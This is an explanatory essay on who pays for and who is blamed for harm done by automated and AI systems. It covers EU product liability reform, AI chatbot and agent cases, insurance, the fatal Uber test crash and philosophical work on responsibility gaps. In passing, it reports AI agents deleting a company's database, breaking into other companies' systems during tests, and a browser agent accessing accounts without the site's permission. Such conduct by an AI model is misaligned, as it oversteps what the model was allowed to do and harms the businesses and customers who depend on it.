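In one invented case, a homeowner has a policy with the automated claims service. A storm tears the tiles off her roof, and the software refuses her €8,000 claim because it wrongly treats her renewed policy as expired. In another, a cyclist buys an electric bike from a factory that runs at night with nobody on the floor. A robot welds the front fork badly and the inspection cameras miss the defect. The fork later snaps on a hill, and the cyclist breaks his arm, pays €2,000 for treatment and loses €6,000 in wages.

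Each has lost €8,000, but they need different kinds of claim to get it back:

| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove | The homeowner | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, and that the other side broke it | Strong, against the insurer | Possible, against the shop |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and a resulting loss | Weak, against the software's provider | Possible, against the factory, but hard to prove |
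| Employer's liability for staff | That an employee committed a wrong at work | Fails unless an employee was careless | Fails unless an employee was careless |
| Strict product liability | A defect, damage, and a link between them | Fails, because she lost only money | Strong, against the bike's manufacturer |

### The refused roof claim

The homeowner's best claim is under her contract with the insurer. She has to show that she had a valid policy, that a storm damaged the roof, and what the repair costs. She doesn't have to prove anything about the software, because the insurer promised to pay and broke that promise, whether a person or software made the decision.

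She will find it harder to recover what the delay cost her, such as a month in a hotel, and the rules vary by country. In Britain, insurers have had to pay within a reasonable time since 2017, and a policyholder can claim for losses that a late payment causes. But an insurer that had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim has a defence.

She has no contract with the provider, so she would have to sue it for negligence. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for pure financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. English courts usually ask whether the defendant took on a responsibility towards the claimant, and the provider has never heard of her. Germany's general negligence rule protects people's health and property but not their wealth as such. French law allows claims for pure financial loss more readily.

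Employers are also liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't at fault. This rule doesn't cover the software, which isn't a person in law and so can't have an employment contract or commit a wrong. The supervisor is an employee, but someone who had three seconds to review the claim may not have been careless. The insurer could still be liable for its own carelessness, for example in failing to test the update.

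Article 82 of the GDPR may also help. It gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation, including an unlawful automated decision under Article 22. To avoid liability, the company has to prove that it was not in any way responsible. A contract claim is a simpler way to recover the €8,000 itself.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about wrong information from an AI system involved a small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot had linked to another page on the airline's website, which said he couldn't, and the airline refused the refund.

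In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay a man C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, its chatbot gave untrue or misleading information, the airline was careless about this, he relied on the information, and he lost money as a result. He could recover a purely financial loss because Air Canada had given him the information directly.

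In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a claim people often attribute to Air Canada when they cite the case. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Low (2024) picked out this passage for other legal academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

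The decision doesn't bind other courts. In the same email discussion, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal found that Air Canada didn't take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it set no test for how accurate a chatbot must be. A company whose chatbot is right 99.9% of the time might have a better defence.

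Courts have so far decided little about compensation for harm done by AI agents. A prominent 2026 ruling was about access to accounts. In March a federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, because Amazon hadn't given permission, even though the customers had. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

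An earlier American case may matter more to people who have no contract with anyone involved. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant continue his discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### The broken bike fork

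The cyclist can bring a contract claim against the shop. Under EU sales law, if a fault appears within a year of delivery, courts generally presume it was there from the start. But that law mainly entitles him to a repair, a replacement or his money back. Whether the shop must also compensate him for the injury to his arm depends on national law, and in Germany it can normally avoid paying by proving that it wasn't at fault. If he had borrowed the bike from a friend, he would have no contract with the shop.

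In a negligence claim, the injured person would have to prove that the factory was careless. The absence of staff on the floor doesn't prove this, because cameras may catch more bad welds than a tired inspector would. The claimant would need an expert to explain what a careful manufacturer would have done, and most of the evidence is inside the factory. The factory's liability for its employees' mistakes might help if a technician had set up the robot badly, but not if everyone had done their job properly.

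Under strict product liability, it doesn't matter how careful the factory was. The cyclist has to prove that the bike was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A bike is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a bike whose fork snaps in normal use is clearly defective.

European countries have had such rules since the 1980s. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces them for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, the cyclist can sue the factory, a company that put its own brand on the bike, or the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the bike. If he can't identify any of these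 companies in the EU, he can ask the shop to name one or its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

Digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as lathes or 3D printers, count as products under the law. If an outside design firm sold the factory a defective file that made the robot weld in the wrong place, the cyclist could sue that firm as well.

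### Software as a product

The Directive also counts software as a product, settling a long-running dispute. It covers AI systems and other software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

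A company doesn't become the manufacturer of someone else's software by using it. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that purely internal use creates no liability as a manufacturer, giving the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. That seems right for bought software, but the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A factory that writes its own robot software and uses it commercially could therefore be liable as the manufacturer if the robot injures a visitor.

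Under the old rules, manufacturers could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service that they control. Suppose that, two years after the sale, the bike maker sends out an update that makes the motor surge at junctions. The company is liable for that defect. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the bike safe, but not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

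Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This may conflict with the "development risk" defence, under which a company escapes liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence would not excuse a bad weld, but a company could try it if a learning system did something that no existing test would have revealed. Courts will have to decide which principle prevails.

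### Getting the evidence

The new rules on evidence may help claimants as much as the wider definition of a product. If the cyclist presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the factory to disclose relevant evidence, such as weld measurements and camera images. The factory may have to compile scattered data into a new document he can understand. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

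Courts must also presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The cyclist can probably establish a defect by pointing to the obvious malfunction. Courts then presume that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind, as a broken fork typically causes a fall. He might therefore win without knowing that a robot had welded the fork.

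A claim about the motor's software would be harder to prove. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, he only has to show that the defect or link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why this makes his case difficult. The company can rebut all of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Sweden's proposals describe the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. That seems overstated for most claims, since the cyclist must still show that something plainly went wrong or that a defect was likely. But Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests this could make the presumptions considerably easier to invoke.

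A company can't disclose what it never recorded, which weakens the disclosure rule. If the law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, courts presume a defect. But a factory with no such duty might decide that keeping fewer records is safer. This would be short-sighted, since the factory would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

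All 27 member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had prepared drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, though some countries may have caught up since.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability law since 1989. Austria has left itself little time. Januschewsky found that its consultation closed on 12 November, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. Northern Ireland is also due to adopt the rules under its post-Brexit arrangements.

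In a country that misses the deadline, the cyclist can't sue a private company directly under the Directive. The court must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as it can. If that isn't enough, he may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that plan to keep the development risk defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A bike sold before the changeover stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market or into service.

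### People who lose only money

The Directive doesn't entitle the homeowner to compensation for the €8,000. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Pure financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't qualify by themselves.

If rain came through the unrepaired roof and ruined her furniture, she could also try claiming for that property damage. She would have to show that the claims software wasn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and a court may well decide that the public's expectations of such software concern its accuracy, not its safety.

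The gap is less serious for her than it sounds, because she can rely on her contract. It is worse for someone whose loan application is wrongly rejected by a bank's software, because the bank never promised to lend. Businesses can't use the Directive either, because only natural persons can claim. That rules out PocketOS and the car rental firms that depended on it, which lost professional data when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database.

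ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The Directive bars companies from using contracts to exclude liability for the injuries and damage it covers, but the ban doesn't extend to money that an agent loses.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, and national law would have determined which losses could be compensated. A rejected borrower in Germany might therefore have gained little.

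The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The argument has since resumed, partly because AI agents have broken into other companies' systems during tests. At a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right objected to more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

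### California and Congress

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to both the insurer and its provider.

AB 316 doesn't make those companies automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence or another recognised wrong, and a company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or should share the blame with someone else. A defendant who can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself might therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The law makes that argument harder to win, mainly by forcing the company to discuss its own choices.

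American states have their own strict product liability rules, which generally also exclude purely financial loss. Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

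Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools with clients. In return, developers would have to publish what their systems can do and how they fail. Professionals would remain responsible for using the tools with care, which works only if they have the time and knowledge to check the output. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027.

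### Whether supervisors raise or lower a company's liability

A company might expect a human supervisor to reduce what it has to pay, most obviously by catching errors before they hurt anyone. A supervisor can also help the company defend a negligence claim, because having someone watch a dangerous machine is often part of taking reasonable care. The company needs evidence for this defence, and a record of the supervisor catching errors planted as tests would be far more persuasive than proof that someone held the job title.

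But a supervisor is also an employee who can be careless. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. If the car had hit a child, the family could have pointed to one person's mistake, which is often easier to prove than a flaw in the software. Their lawyers would also have asked what the assistant could see, because a company will struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if it was on a supervisor's screen.

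The supervisor makes little difference to whether the two hypothetical claimants are owed compensation. The insurer owes the homeowner her money whether or not someone was supervising, and the bike maker is liable for a defective fork even if an excellent inspector passed it.

Who pays may change if the supervisor works for somebody else. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assessed the victims' losses at $129 million and put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict.

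The driver was supposed to supervise the car, and his failure to do so reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. If he had been a Tesla employee, the company would normally have had to pay for his carelessness as well as its own. Rules like this give companies a reason to make customers, rather than employees, do the supervising.

The EU's new Directive removes much of that incentive. If a defective car and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the driver. The manufacturer may still be liable if the inattentive user is the person hurt. Under the preamble, a machine's design should account for its users' foreseeable lack of concentration. Courts may, however, reduce the compensation of an injured person who was at fault.

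Hiring a supervisor probably lowers a company's total costs if the supervisor prevents enough accidents. If the supervisor can't realistically intervene, total costs may rise, because the company pays a salary, prevents few accidents and adds a possible source of human error.

### Proposals for who should pay

One proposal is to make deployers strictly liable. In 2020 the European Parliament called for this rule for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses. The deployer decides where to use the system, how many supervisors to hire and how fast to expand, and is usually the company the victim can identify. It can also demand better terms from its provider. But the deployer can't repair the model, and a small firm may have no bargaining power over a large AI company.

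Others would put more of the cost on the developers of AI models. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the treatment of developers as the most important gap in liability for agents. Only developers can correct a fault in a model that thousands of deployers have bought. The American law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and hold developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous capabilities. He would add punitive damages when a modest accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate.

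A developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model. If an insurer tells a sound model to apply the wrong policy clause, making the developer compensate the people harmed gives the insurer no reason to read its own policies.

The case for developer liability is stronger when harm occurs during testing, because there may be no deployer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a gap here. The Product Liability Directive would help little, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

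In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended, and an AI has no intentions in the relevant sense. Suppose the claims software falsely accuses the homeowner of fraud, and the law makes the insurer liable only if it knew the accusation was false. She would lose her case because nobody at the insurer knew about the accusation.

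Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should hold the people and companies behind an AI to objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk. They also argue that a company shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. The advantage of a negligence rule is that a careful company doesn't pay for every accident. But victims then bear the cost of the accidents the company doesn't pay for, and someone has to pay experts to argue about what reasonable care means for a system that changes every few months.

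Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard borrow from medieval English law on animals. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They call a low-risk system with an owner, such as a city's information chatbot, a Pomeranian, and its owner must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A system that helps prioritise emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified is a fox, largely tolerated although it has no single owner, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf.

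The scheme is easy to remember and fits many cases, including both invented ones, where the companies responsible are obvious. It helps less with compensating people harmed by a wolf, because calling a system ownerless doesn't identify anyone who can pay. Its practical value may be in prevention, because it gives regulators a reason to require every dangerous system to have an owner before anyone switches it on.

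### The innovation objection

Critics of stricter liability argue that it will make companies slower to build and use helpful systems. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, says the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and gives injured people no right to compensation. Kokalari's Green opponent, Kim van Sparrentak, compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she says we never call innovative.

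A better version of the objection is that holding machines, but not people, to strict liability can discourage companies from adopting safer machines. Suppose a company's staff injure 30 people a year, and the company has to compensate only the five whose injuries courts attribute to carelessness. A machine would injure ten people a year, but under strict liability the company would have to compensate all of them. The company therefore has a reason to keep its staff, even though they injure three times as many people.

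The example depends on strict liability applying only to machines. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by applying the same rule to both methods, or by sharing the cost of the machine's injuries through an insurance fund. Makers of ordinary goods in Europe have faced strict liability for about 40 years and still bring out new products. This is weaker evidence for AI, because its makers may find it harder to predict how their products will fail.

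### Suppliers' contracts

After compensating a customer, a company may want its supplier to share the cost. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's total liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If an insurer pays its software supplier €400,000 a year and a fault causes €2.7 million in overpayments, the insurer could recover at most €400,000 and would bear the other €2.3 million. Such contracts often also exclude liability for lost profits.

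The cap doesn't bind the homeowner or the cyclist, who never agreed to it. A bike maker can't use its software supplier's limited liability to reduce what it owes the cyclist. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from a small software company whose code it uses, but the injured person can still sue both.

A large insurer can negotiate a higher liability cap for the errors it fears most. It should also ask for advance notice of updates and access to the provider's records, because without those records it may never be able to prove that the provider was at fault. A small firm buying on standard terms will usually have to accept the cap, so it should consider how much it can afford to lose before deciding what to automate.

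### Insurance and companies that can't pay

Liability insurance might cover the rest, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for general business liability policies. They remove cover for certain harm arising from generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, so they probably wouldn't apply to a robot that only welds. For policies that cover directors and professional errors, W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI.

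Jones Day reports that insurers in Europe are already factoring the new product liability rules into their premiums and tightening their conditions. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies together, because a single software failure may fall partly under each. A company with all three policies may still find that none of them covers a bad payment made by an agent.

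Some insurers now sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays for legal claims and damages if an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. But a chatbot that is 95% accurate, as expected, will still mislead one customer in 20, and the company using it may have to pay for those errors itself.

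A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it can't pay. Suppose the same bad weld injures 40 cyclists, each of whom loses €8,000, and the uninsured bike maker has only €100,000. It owes €320,000, so each cyclist would get only €2,500 even if the company had no other creditors. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that such a company also has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

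The cyclists may be able to turn to an importer, a brand owner or a component maker. If none of them can pay, the Directive allows a member state to use a compensation scheme, preferably without public money, but doesn't require one. Car insurance offers a model, since EU countries require drivers to have insurance and maintain funds for victims of uninsured drivers. Governments could require companies that run dangerous automated systems to have insurance too, if insurers were willing to sell it. Governments might have to create a shared fund for risks that no single insurer will cover.

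## Judging when a supervisor deserves blame

A company can owe compensation for an accident even if nobody in it behaved badly. Whether a particular supervisor behaved badly is a separate question, and people usually ask it after they know the outcome and who was sitting nearest.

### Three conditions for fair blame

Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accounts of blame require roughly that the person knew or should have known what was happening, could have done something about it, and had a reason to act, such as a duty that came with the job.

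The hardest part to judge for supervisors is whether they "should have known". A night watchman who sleeps through a fire doesn't know about it, and we blame him anyway because staying awake was his job. But the same phrase can set a standard nobody could meet. Suppose the lead supervisor of the insurer's claims service watches 40 charts, one for each type of decision, and looks at each in turn for 15 seconds. She sees the storm chart once every ten minutes. If refusals start to climb just after she has looked at it, she can't know for ten minutes, and the first high reading may look like chance. After an hour she has seen six readings, and her failure to react is much harder to excuse.

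The other conditions can fail too. The supervisor can't act if she needs someone else's permission to use the pause button. She may also lack a clear duty, for example if her manager told her to keep the queue moving and leave refusals to the compliance team.

Sometimes a person doesn't meet a condition for blame because of something they did earlier. A driver who falls asleep can't brake, but may have chosen to set off exhausted. A fair judgement must therefore also consider earlier choices, including those of the manager who drew up the shifts.

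### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.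 The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car didn't brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, because a false alarm could make it brake violently for no reason. During that second the system gave Vasquez no warning. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg without braking harder than Uber allowed, and Uber had designed the system in that situation only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

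The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

While the car was moving, Vasquez had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Records from her phone showed that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

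Her account changed. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the system, but its data showed no such use. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the matter.

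### The investigators' findings about Uber

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross the road there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign fault or legal liability, so its finding of probable cause doesn't determine who deserved blame.

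Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Uber had good reason to check, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who broke its ban on phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, so watching ten minutes of video per driver each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours.

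Uber also knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. It trained its drivers for this with motorised dummies, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Yet the company ran tests at night, at up to 45 miles an hour, with software that wasn't designed to account for them.

After the crash Uber put a second person back in the car, fitted cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds, kept the Volvo's braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. Hindsight can make such changes look easier than they were, and the radar problem took engineering work to solve, but adding the second person required no new technology. Uber's managers therefore seem to meet all three conditions for blame: they knew of the dangers or should have, they had the power to reduce them, and it was their job to do so.

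Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Each uneventful trip made looking away seem safer. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the investigators contradicted themselves by explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the supervisor as the cause. That goes a little too far, because a supervisor can still choose to do worse at a job that almost anyone would do badly.

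### Why only the driver faced charges

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Her letter gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

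A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, according to the Phoenix broadcaster KTAR. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty at first.

The evidence probably explains much of the difference in treatment. Prosecutors had a video of one person on one night, her phone records, and a state law against watching a screen while driving. Uber's failings involved many decisions by many people, and Arizona had hardly any testing rules that those decisions could break. If this explanation is right, she was treated differently largely because her conduct was easier to prosecute, which doesn't establish that she was more at fault than Uber.

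In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to compensate all the victims for their financial losses. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with no second employee in the car. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and never faced criminal charges.

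The Maricopa County Attorney said after the hearing that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). This holds Vasquez to the standard of an ordinary driver. But ordinary drivers have to steer, and soon drift out of their lane if they look at a phone, while Vasquez's car kept its lane without her.

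### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Many early accounts blamed operator error, although the designers had installed a light that could mislead the operators.

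In Tempe, the only person in the car bore the whole criminal penalty, as Elish's idea would predict. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests, because she could have stopped the car by pressing the brake. The term would fit almost perfectly if she had been daydreaming, since minds wander unintentionally in a job like hers. On the investigators' version of events, though, she chose to start a television show, so she deserved some blame. The managers who left her alone in the car and didn't check the videos also deserved some, whether or not they could be held criminally liable.

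### The responsibility gap

Tempe offers several candidates for blame. Some philosophers worry about the opposite case, in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias set out this "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Control: people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
- Learning: some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control them in this way.
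- Gap: nobody is therefore responsible for what those machines do.
- Injustice: we can't accept this, because our sense of justice demands that someone answer for serious harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and kills soldiers who have surrendered, and argued that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers can't control what it learns and may have warned that it could attack the wrong people. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished and therefore can't be responsible. Sparrow concluded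 that using such weapons would be wrong.

Both arguments apply only to machines whose behavior nobody can predict. They don't apply to the Uber car, because its designers chose the one-second delay and the other features that mattered most. They also don't apply to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on simple arithmetic.

### Three replies

A common objection to the premise that responsibility requires control is that people chose to deploy the machine and are responsible for that choice. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry summer can't predict where the sparks will land, but we still hold them responsible if a neighbour's barn catches fire. The same reasoning applies to Sparrow's officer, who knew that the weapon would pick its own targets.

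Daniel Tigard went further, arguing in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes demanding explanations and correcting behaviour as well as blaming people. Losing control may rule out one of these practices and leave the others in place, so on his view the gap doesn't follow even if the learning premise is true. The reply works well against the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense. It works less well for a bereaved family who want to know who did wrong, because if the company deployed its machine carefully, there may be nobody to blame.

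Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, accept that there is a problem but deny that it is a single gap or that only learning machines cause it. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What it might look like at the insurer | A possible cure |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A wrong refusal does harm, but no individual deserves blame for it | Clear duties, and enough control to carry them out |
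| Moral accountability | The supervisor can't explain the refusal, even to herself | Software that gives its reasons, and training in how to read them |
| Public accountability | Regulators and customers can't find out how the company decides | Records and a duty to disclose them |
| Active responsibility | The engineers don't think preventing wrong refusals is their job | Training, and goals that include the people affected |

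The insurer and the cures in the table are illustrations, but they show why the distinction is useful. Punishing someone after a failure doesn't give a customer the explanation they want, and better explanations won't prevent failures if nobody thinks prevention is their job.

John Danaher denies the injustice premise, at least for some cases. In a 2022 paper he considered tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them, and may carry guilt and other people's blame for years without having done anything wrong. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor this, so a responsibility gap could sometimes be welcome. Danaher recognises that delegation also has drawbacks, and his argument covers few ordinary failures. Wrongly refusing 400 storm claims isn't a tragic choice, because the insurer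 could have paid them and it would have been right to do so.

### Meaningful human control

If lack of control creates the gap, one answer is to design systems that people do control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button without understanding what would follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in 2018. Baum and colleagues summarise its two conditions, tracking and tracing.

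A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that different reasons would lead to different behaviour. Those reasons can be immediate, such as the need to brake for a pedestrian, or broader, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car may handle every junction perfectly and still drive the whole route in a way its owner would reject.

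The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch every action. A well-designed lift may therefore be under meaningful human control when nobody is watching it. Having ten people watch screens may not be enough to put a claims service under such control.

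The Uber car failed the tracking condition. A person walking across its path was a strong reason to slow down, but for more than four seconds the car didn't adjust its speed for her. The tracing condition is harder to judge, because the engineers who understood the software weren't on the road, and Vasquez, who was, had no part in designing the one-second delay.

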